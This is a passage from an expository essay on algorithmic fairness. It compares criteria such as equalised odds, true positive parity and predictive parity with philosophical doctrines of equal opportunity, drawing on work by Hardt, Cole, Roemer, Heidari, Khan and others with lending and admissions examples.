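Hardt and colleagues use the recorded outcome instead of a similarity measure. In lending, two applicants count as alike if both would repay, and true positive parity gives them the same chance of approval. Equalised odds extends this to people who would default, so among applicants with the same outcome, the chance of approval is the same for every group.

A perfect predictor always meets both conditions, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Better prediction therefore makes both easier to meet.

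Hardt and colleagues also argue about who should bear the losses when a model predicts poorly. If it predicts poorly for a small group, a profit-seeking lender may refuse most of its members because it cannot tell which of them would repay. True positive parity requires the lender to approve the same share of borrowers who would repay in that group as in any other, and to absorb the losses from extra defaults. This seems sensible, since the lender, unlike the applicants, can invest in better prediction. The argument assumes that the recorded outcome is reliable, which Hardt and colleagues say users must check in each setting where they apply the rule.

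### Adjusting a finished model

Hardt and colleagues' method corrects the finished model without changing how it is trained. If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, the correction consists of two probabilities for each group: the chance of approving someone the model approved, and the chance of approving someone it rejected.

Plotting each group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis shows what these corrections can achieve. Suppose a model puts the first group at (20%, 80%) and the second at (20%, 60%). By adding lotteries, the lender can move a group's point anywhere inside a four-sided figure. Its corners are the results of rejecting everyone, approving everyone, following the model, and reversing its recommendations. True positive parity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height. Equalised odds requires them to coincide,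 so the shared point must lie inside both figures.

In this example, the second group's figure lies wholly inside the first group's. Unless one kind of mistake is far more costly than the other, the best shared point is the second group's current point, (20%, 60%). To move the first group there, the lender would have to randomly reject about 27% of the first-group applicants the model approved and randomly approve about 7% of those it rejected. This would make decisions worse for the first group without benefiting anyone in the second.

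Scores allow better corrections. As the lender lowers its threshold, a group's point moves along its ROC curve from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). For true positive parity, the lender picks a true positive rate and gives each group the fixed threshold that achieves it, with no lottery. Equalised odds is harder because the groups must share a point, and their curves may not cross anywhere useful. The lender may then need two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and drawing lots in between. The shared point can never be above the lowest curve, so no group's decisions can be more accurate than those for the group that is hardest to predict.

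Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the data, the best corrected rule is also the best of all rules that meet the condition. A nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal rule. They still regard the correction as a last resort for decision-makers who can no longer get better data.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups. Default again meant falling 90 days behind on any account, here within 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a mistaken approval costs it about 4.6 times as much as a mistaken refusal.

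| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| True positive parity | Separately, to approve the same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
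| Demographic parity | Separately, to approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing compared with the maximum-profit rule, and it also changes little for applicants. Under both rules, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. True positive parity removed the gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

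Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as true positive parity. The scores predicted default most accurately for White people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Lending also became more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get loans.

These percentages illustrate the criteria and are not forecasts of a bank's losses. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because the higher default rate made the differences between the criteria easier to see. An 18% chance of defaulting on any account corresponded to about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

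### The same statistics, opposite verdicts

All the criteria in the study use only each person's group, outcome, and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such tests *oblivious*, and they proved a limit on them with two imaginary situations.

In the first case, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and a fact that reveals the applicant's group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. About 88% of one group repay, compared with about 12% of the other. The most accurate score combines the financial record with a bonus or penalty for ancestry, so two people with identical records but from different groups get different scores.

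In the second situation, repayment depends only on wealth, which is unevenly spread between the groups. The most accurate score is therefore a person's wealth, so two equally wealthy people get the same score whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that every combination of group, outcome and score is equally common in both situations, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. Both scores violate equalised odds by the same amount. In the first situation, the lender can fix this by ignoring ancestry and using the financial record alone. In the second, it must adjust scores by group, so equally wealthy people no longer get the same score. If wealth is a relevant qualification for a loan, formal equal opportunity supports the first correction and conflicts with the second.

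This result is a serious problem for the claim that a condition on decisions can capture the doctrine. Adding the applicants' data to the test solves it only if the evaluator also knows what each item means or what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a system is fair. They recommend using the test to find problems that deserve investigation.

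The criteria can also miss violations that occur before any decision. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical case in which a random half of one group's loan applicants decide not to apply. None of the rates change, so a bank that had discouraged them would still pass every test, even though formal equal opportunity requires that positions be open to all.

### Forerunners in educational testing

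American researchers on educational and employment testing worked out most of these criteria between 1966 and 1976, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted scrutiny of tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the parallels with those in machine learning. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal probabilities of getting the job. His definition is a special case of the similarity condition, with the chance of success as the measure. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described equalised odds in 1976 but did not endorse it.

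True positive parity, now known as equal opportunity, dates from 1973. Nancy Cole called it the "equal opportunity model" in *Bias in Selection*. She argued that an applicant who could succeed deserves a fair chance of selection, and that institutions should bear the burden of improving their predictions. Hardt and colleagues made much the same argument in 2016.

One of Cole's examples shows why the idea appeals to people. In it, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and the test predicts performance much less well for the minority. If the institution admits the applicants with the highest predicted performance, it admits nobody from the minority, although about 16% of them could succeed. Under Cole's rule, applicants who could succeed have the same chance of admission in both groups, and the expected success rate among those admitted falls only from 81% to 75%.

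Research on the criteria almost stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the number of competing definitions, which left no clear way to decide when to prefer one over another. In 2001 Cole herself judged that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Some early researchers had already concluded that each criterion rested on values that needed open discussion. Matching the criteria to philosophical doctrines is one way to have that discussion.

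### Matching the criteria to the formal doctrines

Khan and colleagues match calibration within groups and predictive parity to formal equal opportunity. They treat the score as a measure of merit, so both conditions seem to mean that people of equal merit get the same outcome whatever their group. They match equal error rates to Fishkin's formal-plus version, which corrects for tests that misjudge some groups. On their account, the formal doctrine rewards past performance, while formal-plus is meant to estimate future performance accurately.

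The first half of this mapping relies on an ambiguity in the word "outcome". Formal equal opportunity is about who receives a loan, but calibration and predictive parity are about who repays one. A lender with a perfectly calibrated score could still require a score of 0.7 from one group and 0.9 from another, which would violate the formal doctrine. To express the doctrine, these metrics would need at least a common threshold as well.

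Predictive parity usually fails when everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a calibrated score of 0.7 or 0.9. If 80 of 100 approved applicants in the first group score 0.9 and the rest score 0.7, 86 will repay. If the proportions are reversed in the second group, 74 will repay. These rates differ, so predictive parity fails even though the lender has treated people with the same score identically. Predictive parity is therefore a poor expression of the formal doctrine.

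Calibration is also very easy to satisfy. *Relative notions of fairness* calls it a "sanity check" and points out that a model can be highly accurate for one group, assign everyone in another group that group's average, and still be calibrated. A careful borrower in the second group would get the same score as a careless one. Formal equal opportunity therefore requires calibration, a common threshold, and a score that reflects individual qualifications.

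### Compensatory points and group thresholds

The second half of the mapping concerns Fishkin's proposal to "give compensatory bonus points" to people whose future performance a test predictably underestimates, so that predictions become more accurate. Khan and colleagues say that true positive parity, with the method Hardt and colleagues use to achieve it, "exactly captures" this idea. Lowering a group's threshold by one point has the same effect as adding one point to its members' scores, but Fishkin's proposal and Hardt and colleagues' method may require different numbers of points.

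Two of Cole's examples let us compare them. In the first, the test underestimates minority applicants, who score one point lower on average than majority applicants but perform equally well. Predictions are most accurate with cut-offs of −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority, and true positive parity gives the same cut-offs. Either way, minority applicants receive a one-point bonus that matches the test's error, so Khan and colleagues are right in this case.

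In the second example, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, but the minority has lower averages on both the test and later performance. Fishkin's reasoning does not support a bonus here, because the test does not underestimate anyone on account of their group. A single cut-off of 0.71 admits 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. True positive parity sets cut-offs of −0.02 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority, a bonus of 0.83 points, and admits 16.4% of the minority. On Cole's figures, the lowest-scoring minority applicant admitted has about a 50% chance of success, while majority applicants with a 65% chance are rejected.

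The difference arises because the test is imperfect. Some people who would succeed get mediocre scores, and their scores tend to be lower in a group whose average is lower. Using the same cut-off for both groups therefore misses more of them in the lower-scoring group, even though a given score means the same thing in both.

Group thresholds that equalise true positive rates are equivalent to Fishkin's points only in special cases. His proposal is closer to recalculating scores separately for each group, so that people with the same score have the same prospects, and then applying one cut-off. The recalculated scores would be calibrated within groups, the condition Khan and colleagues assign to the plain formal doctrine.

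How often real tests resemble the first example is a factual question. Khan and colleagues say that the SAT underestimates the college potential of less privileged students. In the early 1970s, Cole reported that college admissions studies very rarely found such underprediction for racial and ethnic minorities. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' college grades, but they add that the grades may be more biased than the test. If the studies are right and the grades are unbiased, formal-plus equal opportunity would not justify bonus points for Black applicants and might justify deductions.

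True positive parity can still be defended on other grounds. Cole, like Hardt and colleagues, argues that people who would succeed should not suffer because an institution predicts poorly for their group. This principle concerns who should bear the consequences of uncertain predictions, and it needs its own defence, including an account of why unequal error rates are unfair. Group adjustments also face legal limits. In 1991, the United States banned ranking applicants' test scores within their own ethnic group.

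### Where the view applies

Khan and colleagues stress that doctrines of equal opportunity apply only to decisions that distribute a good according to a relevant qualification, such as those about loans, jobs and college places. They do not apply to facial recognition, because nobody is better qualified than anyone else to have their face recognised. A system that fails more often on some groups' faces may be unjust, but not because it runs an unfair competition. Lotteries for low-rent housing or immigration visas also fall outside the formal doctrine when all the applicants have equally good claims.

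The doctrines are harder to apply to criminal justice. COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, has been at the centre of debates about fairness criteria. Khan and colleagues apply the doctrines to it by treating its scores as a way of distributing counselling and similar help, but they add that nobody should use such an algorithm at all. The doctrines fit badly when courts use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of releases.

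## Second view: economic models of equal opportunity supply the missing measures

Economists have spent decades studying how far people's incomes depend on their backgrounds, and they needed definitions of equal opportunity exact enough to test on survey data. Supporters of the second view think machine learning researchers can borrow these definitions. A government policy and a predictive model both affect who gets what, so a test designed for policies might also work for models.

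### Circumstance, effort and rank

In John Roemer's model, a person's outcome depends on her circumstances, her effort and the policy in force. Circumstances are the factors society does not hold her responsible for, such as her parents' income. "Effort" covers all the factors society does hold her responsible for, so it is much broader than hard work. A policy gives equal opportunity to the extent that people's outcomes depend only on their effort. Roemer leaves each society to decide politically which factors count as circumstances.

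People with the same circumstances form a *type*. Roemer's most distinctive idea is to compare effort between types by each person's rank within their own type. Suppose effort means hours of study, and children of one type study less because their homes are crowded. The typical number of hours is then a fact about the type, and no individual child is responsible for it. A girl who studies more than 80% of the children in her type therefore counts as having tried as hard as a boy from another type who studies more than 80% of the children in his, even if he studies twice as long.

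Heidari and colleagues compare two ways of measuring effort using four job applicants, with years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If effort is measured in years, Alice and Bob must have the same job prospects, so sexism must not hold Alice back. If it is measured by rank within each gender, Alice must have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among the applicants of their gender. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may get a worse job than Alice even though they have the same education. Heidari and colleagues call the first approach Rawlsian and the second luck egalitarian.

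Ranking within types can conflict with formal equal opportunity. Ben has two more years of education than Alice, and an employer who needs the extra education will consider him better qualified. Roemer's ranks are meant to capture what people deserve credit for, which may not be what makes them good at the job.

### Luck as a third factor

Roemer's original model has no separate place for luck. Once he has accounted for circumstances, he treats all remaining differences in outcome as effort, so a person who happens to meet a generous employer appears to have worked harder. Roemer has acknowledged this as a shortcoming. Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, add luck as a third factor and propose this condition:

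F(y | c, e) = F(y | c′, e), for all circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e

Here F is the distribution of outcomes, y. Two people who make the same effort may fare differently, but their circumstances must not change their chances of each outcome. For example, luck plays a part in any job search, and equal opportunity probably requires only that this luck does not favour one ethnic group over another.

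The condition has the same form as the formula F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), with circumstances in place of s and effort in place of d, so it also leaves open which factors belong in each category. Lefranc and colleagues point out that nearly everyone counts family connections as a circumstance, while people disagree about inherited talent, a military draft lottery and a gamble taken knowingly. The condition expresses Rawls's principle if effort includes talent and ability, and is closer to luck egalitarianism if effort includes only responsible choices.

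The economists' main contribution is a way to test for equal opportunity without data on effort, which household surveys rarely record. If effort means a person's rank within their type, every type has the same distribution of effort by definition. Equal opportunity then implies that every type also has the same distribution of outcomes. So if the children of manual workers and the children of professionals have different distributions of income, their opportunities are unequal.

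Lefranc and colleagues show with an example that the reverse does not follow. In each of two types, half the people make a low effort and half make a high effort, and luck decides which of two equally likely outcomes each person gets.

| | Low effort | High effort | Whole type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Second type | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

The two types have identical overall outcomes, but people who work hard do better in the first. Comparing types without measuring effort fully tests for equal opportunity only under Roemer's stricter assumptions: effort means a person's rank within their type, luck is not a separate factor, and more effort always brings a better outcome.

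Few societies will meet the full condition, so Lefranc and colleagues also define weaker versions. In one, opportunities are unequal only if, at some level of effort, every risk-averse person would prefer the prospects of one type to those of another. They applied their methods to French household surveys from 1979 to 2000, using the father's occupation as the circumstance, and found that inequality of opportunity for income tended to fall.

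### Replacing the policy with a predictive model

Heidari and colleagues treat a predictive model, h, as the policy. They divide the facts about a person into those for which she is accountable and those for which she is not, z, and leave the division itself to experts and the people affected. Their main example is a business that uses a model to set salaries. An employee's *actual utility*, a, is what she gains from the salary she receives. Her *effort-based utility*, d, is what she ought to gain given the factors for which she is accountable, such as education and experience. The difference between them is the advantage she gets from the model:

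u = a − d

A positive u means that she receives more than she deserves, and a negative u means that she receives less. Equal opportunity requires people who deserve the same to have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever their z:

F(u | z, d) = F(u | z′, d)

This makes fairness depend on who benefits and who suffers from a model's mistakes. If the labels matched what people deserved and the model predicted every label correctly, u would be zero for everyone. Real models make mistakes that help some people and harm others.

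For yes-or-no decisions, different choices of a and d turn the condition into familiar fairness criteria. As in the paper, the decision follows the prediction, Ŷ.

| Criterion | What a person deserves (d) | What she receives (a) | Doctrine, according to Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision, Ŷ | Rawls's principle |
| Equalised odds | Her label, Y | The decision, Ŷ | Rawls's principle |
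| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The squared error, (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawls's principle |
| Predictive parity, for people refused as well as people selected | The prediction, Ŷ | Her label, Y | Luck egalitarianism |

The proof for equalised odds is short. Let a = Ŷ and d = Y, so that u = Ŷ − Y. The condition then requires, for each label y and every level of advantage u:

P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | z′, Y = y)

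Everyone compared here has the same label, so Y is just the constant y and can move to the other side of the inequality:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | z′, Y = y)

Since Ŷ can only be 0 or 1, this holds for every u exactly when the chance of each decision is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | z′, Y = y), for ŷ = 0 and 1 and y = 0 and 1

This is equalised odds. Every step also works in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

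The earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants meets both. Among applicants who would succeed, 80% in each group get what they deserve (u = 0) and 20% get less (u = −1). Among those who would fail, 20% in each group get more than they deserve (u = 1) and 80% get what they deserve (u = 0).

Subtracting d does not change this result, because the condition only compares people with the same d. The mathematics is therefore uncontroversial, and the argument depends only on whether the label records what people deserve.

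### The moral assumptions behind the matches

Heidari and colleagues see exposing such assumptions as a main benefit of their framework. Anyone who uses equalised odds as a measure of equal opportunity assumes that all people with the same label are equally deserving. On that assumption, a borrower who repaid a loan because her parents covered the instalments would deserve a new one as much as a borrower who repaid without help. Heidari and colleagues also warn that labels may reflect past injustice, and they accept equalised odds only where someone has carefully examined the assumption that people with the same label are equally deserving.

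Demographic parity assumes that everyone is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an invasive medical examination, which helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. All patients have an equal claim to the right treatment, but Heidari and colleagues conclude that the examination should satisfy equalised odds rather than demographic parity, so that sick patients of every race have the same chance of being examined and healthy patients of every race have the same chance of avoiding it. Even with the framework, it is easy to choose the wrong a and d for a real case.

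Equal accuracy is more obviously flawed because it counts helpful and harmful mistakes alike. Paying an employee more than she deserves and paying her less would both count as errors.

Predictive parity assumes that people deserve whatever the model predicts for them and that the benefit lies in the later outcome. Heidari and colleagues compare this to drink-driving laws, which punish equally risky drivers equally even though only some of them crash. They also describe an online course with a difficult oral exam, in which students who fail must wait a year to try again. A model uses students' study habits to advise them on whether they are ready to take it. Passing is the benefit, and students are plausibly responsible for how they study, so those whom the model expects to pass should be equally likely to pass whatever their race. The assumptions suit lending less well, because an applicant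 wants the loan itself and may not be responsible for her predicted risk.

Heidari and colleagues explain that the fairness criteria conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve, and usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting.

The match between predictive parity and Roemer's model also has a technical problem, because it holds only if the groups have equal selection rates. Roemer compares people of the same rank within their type, while predictive parity compares people with the same prediction. The proof treats the two possible predictions as two ranks, but people of the same rank can receive different predictions. Suppose we line up each group of 100 applicants from the earlier example, with the rejected first and the selected last. The 60th person in the first group is selected, because half of that group is, but the 60th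 person in the second group is rejected, because only 32 people there are selected. Lefranc and colleagues note that ranks work properly only if no block of people share the same level of effort, and a yes-or-no prediction puts everyone into one of two blocks.

### Whether equalised odds expresses Rawls's principle

Khan and colleagues say this framework inspired their own, but they reject its treatment of Rawls. They object mainly that it reduces his principle to a test of single decisions, when the principle concerns people's chances over their whole lives. A lender could satisfy equalised odds on every application in a society where poor children never get the chance to develop their talents.

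This objection succeeds, and one of the framework's own requirements strengthens it. Heidari and colleagues say that on the Rawlsian version, people's circumstances must not affect what they deserve. If circumstances had no effect on who repays a loan, we would expect groups to repay at similar rates. Equalised odds would then also produce similar approval rates, so nobody would need to choose between it and demographic parity. Where repayment rates differ greatly, the repayment label probably reflects more than what Rawls meant by talent and willingness to use it.

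The other objection is to Heidari and colleagues' view that Rawls's principle requires an absolute measure of effort, one that means the same for everyone, such as years of education. Khan and colleagues call this a misconception and cite Lefranc and colleagues, whose condition allows effort to be measured either absolutely or by rank. Khan and colleagues are right that the principle does not require an absolute measure, but that does not make it wrong to use one. Lefranc and colleagues themselves doubt that Roemer's argument for ranks still works when effort includes inherited talent, as it does on Rawls's view. The dispute does not affect the proof, which assumes only that people with the same label are equally deserving.

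Khan and colleagues accept the framework's use of Roemer's model, which they regard as an economic doctrine. They are too generous, because they also hold that luck egalitarianism covers whole lives, so their main objection applies to it too.

The claims that survive are conditional. For example, if a label records what people deserve and the decision is what benefits them, then equalised odds gives equally deserving people the same chances whatever their group. An engineer can use such a claim to explain and defend a choice of criterion, but it does not show that a lender has met Rawls's requirements.

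### Protecting the worst-off group

Models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, raise a further difficulty. People can then have any number of different ranks, and the model that is best for the worst-off type at one rank may be poor at another. Heidari and colleagues adopt one of the compromises that Roemer suggested, which is to average over all the ranks in each type and make the lowest average as high as possible:

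maximise over h: the smallest group average of u, subject to L(h) ≤ ε

L(h) is the model's prediction error and ε is the most error the user will accept. The aim is to raise the lowest average rather than make the averages equal, because making the better-off group worse off could equalise them without helping anyone. For many common models, computers can solve the problem efficiently.

Averaging over every rank in a group is the same as averaging over all its members, so the ranks disappear from the calculation. Heidari and colleagues present this as an advantage, since nobody has to specify what each person deserves. But it also removes the comparison between people at the same effort rank, which made Roemer's theory a theory of equal opportunity. In the example from Lefranc and colleagues, both types have an average outcome of 2.5, so neither counts as worse off, even though high-effort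 people average 3.5 in the first type and 3 in the second.

Defining utility as a − d brings desert back in, but opposite mistakes within a group then cancel out. In the earlier example of two groups of 100, a is the decision and d is the label. In the first group, 10 undeserved approvals offset 10 undeserved refusals, for an average of zero. In the second, 16 undeserved approvals outweigh 4 undeserved refusals, for an average of 0.12. The first group is therefore worse off by this measure, even though equalised odds holds. But an applicant who deserved a loan and was refused gains nothing when someone else in her group gets one undeservedly.

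The measure is therefore closer to Rawls's difference principle, which concerns how well the least advantaged fare, than to his principle of fair equality of opportunity. That may be a good aim for a model, but it needs a defence that doesn't rest on equality of opportunity.

Heidari and colleagues tested the measure on data about 1,994 American communities, with 101 features for each, such as average family income and the number of police officers per head. A linear regression predicted violent crime on a reversed scale from 0 to 1, so that higher values meant safer communities. They compared communities where most residents were White with communities where most were Black, Hispanic or Asian. With y for actual safety and ŷ for predicted safety, they gave each kind its own utility function:

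Majority White: u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ

Majority non-White: u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

The baseline was an earlier method that pushes predictions upwards within the same error limit and tends to equalise the average sizes of over-predictions and under-predictions between groups. As the researchers allowed more error, the baseline quickly eliminated these differences in error between groups but left the worse-off group with very low average utility. The new method raised that group's average utility, but the differences in error grew. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating" effects on a disadvantaged group.

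The utility functions greatly weaken this conclusion. Heidari and colleagues say that they invented the functions for illustration. If predictions are accurate, a majority-White community never has a utility above 1, and any other community never has one below 1. For example, a community with a safety value of 0.5 has a utility of 0.875 if it is majority White and 2.25 if it is not. So unless the errors are large, the "disadvantaged" group in the experiment is the majority-White one. Its utility also falls when the model predicts that it is safer, so a baseline that pushes predictions upwards was bound to do badly. The experiment shows that training a model for one goal can harm another, but it provides no evidence about real disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

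### Fair equality of chances

Two members of the same team later worked with the philosopher Anders Herlitz on a more general principle. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, require that:

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

U is the benefit or harm to a person, and E is its expected value. J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes under one's preferred theory of justice, which could be need or contribution as well as responsibility. G is a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many parts of life. People with equally strong claims must therefore have the same expected benefit whatever their group.

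The principle applies to procedures that aim at a just result but sometimes fail, such as criminal trials. Every conviction of an innocent person is unjust. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent White men, the procedure is also unfair. If they happen to convict innocent people born on odd dates more often, the procedure may still be fair, because people born on odd dates are not a social group.

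Loi and colleagues use the principle to choose between criteria. In one case, they consider a city that gives families cash to keep children in school, and assume that the children with a claim to it are those who would otherwise leave early. The benefit is the decision and the justification is the label, so the principle requires equalised odds. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that, if Black children are more likely to leave school, the White children who receive cash will on average be less likely to leave than the Black children who receive it. The city would also have to know which recipients would have left without the money, which it can't observe.

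A case that calls for predictive parity is harder to find. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars and recommends racing only to those with a low enough risk of a fatal crash. They suppose that drivers who get this recommendation deserve to survive, and that drivers who race despite a warning have no comparable claim to survival. Survival is then the benefit and the recommendation its justification. They admit that this moral theory is unusual and say they chose it to make the point. Their brief insurance example is more convincing. Customers who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims whatever their group.

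Loi and colleagues present the principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and a random lottery would satisfy it. They also accept that in most real cases the principle may support neither equalised odds nor predictive parity.

Satisfying parity criteria also does not give individuals equal chances. The philosopher Sune Holm defended these criteria by appeal to John Broome's idea that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's idea concerns each individual's own chances, which the criteria do not equalise. For example, a lender with an 80% true positive rate might be certain to approve 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay and certain to refuse the other 10.

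Fair equality of chances avoids the dispute over Rawls because it is not meant to express his principle. But it can also express theories based on need, which are not about equal opportunity, and whoever applies it must choose J, which specifies what justifies inequality. Once they have chosen J, they can use it to state a doctrine exactly.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) develops a similar framework, in which fairness metrics differ in how they measure benefit and in which moral claims they assume. The paper proposes going beyond equality between groups, partly because equality can sometimes hurt marginalised groups. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, found cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

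### Choosing how much unequal opportunity matters

Equalising chances and maximising the lowest average are not the only options. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derive a measure that lets the user decide how much weight to give to unequal opportunity:

V = −(1/θ) ln Σ q(s) e^(−θU(s))

Here q(s) is the share of the population in type s, U(s) is the expected utility of that type's income distribution, and the sum runs over all types. θ represents aversion to unequal opportunity. At θ = 0, V is defined as the population's average utility. As θ grows, V approaches the utility of the worst-off type, so Heidari and colleagues' measure resembles this extreme case.

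Wienand and colleagues describe a society in which everyone earns either $1 or $2. The 20% of people with rich parents have a 90% chance of earning $2, and the 80% with poor parents have a 40% chance, so half the population earns each amount. If utility is the logarithm of income, the society at θ = 0 is as good as one where everyone earns $1.41 for certain. At θ = 5 this equivalent income falls to $1.37, and people with poor parents receive 96% of the weight in the calculation instead of 80%. As θ increases further, the equivalent income approaches $1.32. If parents' wealth made no difference and half of each group earned $2, the equivalent income would be $1.41 at every θ.

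The measure combines opportunity with prosperity, so a rich society with unequal opportunities can score higher than a poor one with equal opportunities. It also treats each type's income distribution as that type's opportunities, without observing effort. Wienand and colleagues use it to compare whole societies. Anyone judging a lending model this way would first have to estimate how the model changes the incomes of each type.

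The choice of θ can also decide the result. Wienand and colleagues applied the measure to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, using the link between parents' and children's incomes as a sign of unequal opportunity. Mobility fell substantially between people born in the 1950s and the 1960s, but at a low, still plausible θ, social welfare did not fall correspondingly. They also compared American regions. Even with θ limited to a narrow range, they could rarely rank generations or regions unambiguously.

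## Third view: decisions should correct for past disadvantage

A lender or college sees only records that people's circumstances have already shaped. Supporters of the third view, the middle view of equal opportunity, want decision-makers to correct for this. They think a college should judge an applicant partly as she would have been with chances in life comparable to those of other applicants.

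*Relative notions of fairness* sets out the moral case. A girl who attended a bad school because of past discrimination has already suffered an injustice, and a college that rejects her for the grades she got there adds to it, even if those grades accurately predict how she would do in college. The case is strongest for decisions that can each change the course of a life, such as college admission. Better school funding would help future applicants but comes too late for people applying now. Society also loses whatever the rejected applicants could have contributed.

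Someone who loses a college place to an applicant with lower grades may object that her own qualifications are better. A defender of this view can reply that the college still selects on merit, but estimates what each applicant's merit would be under comparable conditions. This reply works only if someone can make that estimate. The college may also have to consider facts such as race, because they help explain what chances an applicant has had.

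A Texas law avoids both difficulties. It guarantees a place at a state-funded university to everyone who graduates in the top 10% of their high school class. Students compete only with others from the same school, so they lose nothing if the school was poor. This resembles Roemer's ranking within types, with each school as a type, and nobody has to guess what grades a student would have got elsewhere. But the law ignores differences within a school, so a surgeon's child and a cleaner's child in the same class compete as if they had the same chances.

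### Looking backward and looking forward

Khan and colleagues describe two problems with formally fair competitions. Before a competition, privileged people use their advantages to build qualifications. Afterwards, the winners get training and experience that help them win the next one, while the losers fall further behind. Khan and colleagues classify the doctrines partly by whether they concern what people have done or how they will do.

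| | Backward-facing | Forward-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | Formal equal opportunity | Formal-plus equal opportunity |
| Fair chances in life | Luck egalitarianism | Rawls's principle |

They then turn luck egalitarianism and Rawls's principle into procedures for a single decision. Under the luck egalitarian procedure, a college adjusts applicants' scores for their circumstances and selects on the adjusted scores. Under the Rawlsian procedure, it also adjusts the scores, to estimate native talent. After selecting, it gives people whatever extra help they need to have equal prospects in the next competition.

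The top row of the table is less convincing than the bottom row. Formal equal opportunity may reward past performance, as in a school prize, but Arneson also counts bank lending based on expected profit, which is a forward-looking criterion. The Rawlsian procedure also covers much less than Rawls's principle. Khan and colleagues criticised Heidari and colleagues for reducing the principle to single decisions, but their own version extends only to the next competition. They fairly describe it as a modern reinterpretation.

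### One admissions round under four doctrines

Suppose the test scores of two groups of applicants follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 150 points. The first group averages 1,100 and the second 950. As in a similar example from Khan and colleagues, the groups are equally talented and the gap comes entirely from circumstances.

| Doctrine | Cut-offs for the first and second groups | Share admitted | What else the college must know |
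|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1,200 for both | 25% and 5% | Whether the score measures relevant qualifications |
| Formal-plus, if the test underestimates the second group by 50 points | 1,200 and 1,150 | 25% and 9% | How students from each group with a given score later perform |
| Luck egalitarian | 1,226 and 1,076 | 20% of each | Whether rank within a group reflects effort |
| Rawlsian | 1,226 and 1,076, plus support | 20% of each | Whether rank reflects talent, and what support would equalise later prospects |

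The luck egalitarian college admits someone from the second group with a score of 1,080 and rejects someone from the first with 1,220. It also needs more places. If the groups are equally large, a single cut-off of 1,200 admits 15% of all applicants. To admit 15% of each group instead, the college would need cut-offs of about 1,255 for the first group and 1,105 for the second.

Khan and colleagues compare two college applicants with the same rank within their groups, Alice from the lower-scoring group and Bob from the higher-scoring one. A luck egalitarian takes their equal ranks to mean equal effort and admits both. A Rawlsian also admits both, but takes the ranks to mean equal talent, and then offers Alice tutoring and a scholarship, since she would otherwise have to work harder than Bob to do equally well. But a rank cannot measure effort and talent separately, and it probably reflects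 a mixture of them. Luck egalitarians regard talent as luck, so they should want to remove its influence, and the college would need other evidence to do that.

### Counterfactual fairness

Ranking within groups avoids asking how a particular applicant would have scored in other circumstances. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a condition that depends on the answer. A prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group:

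P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every prediction y and every group a′

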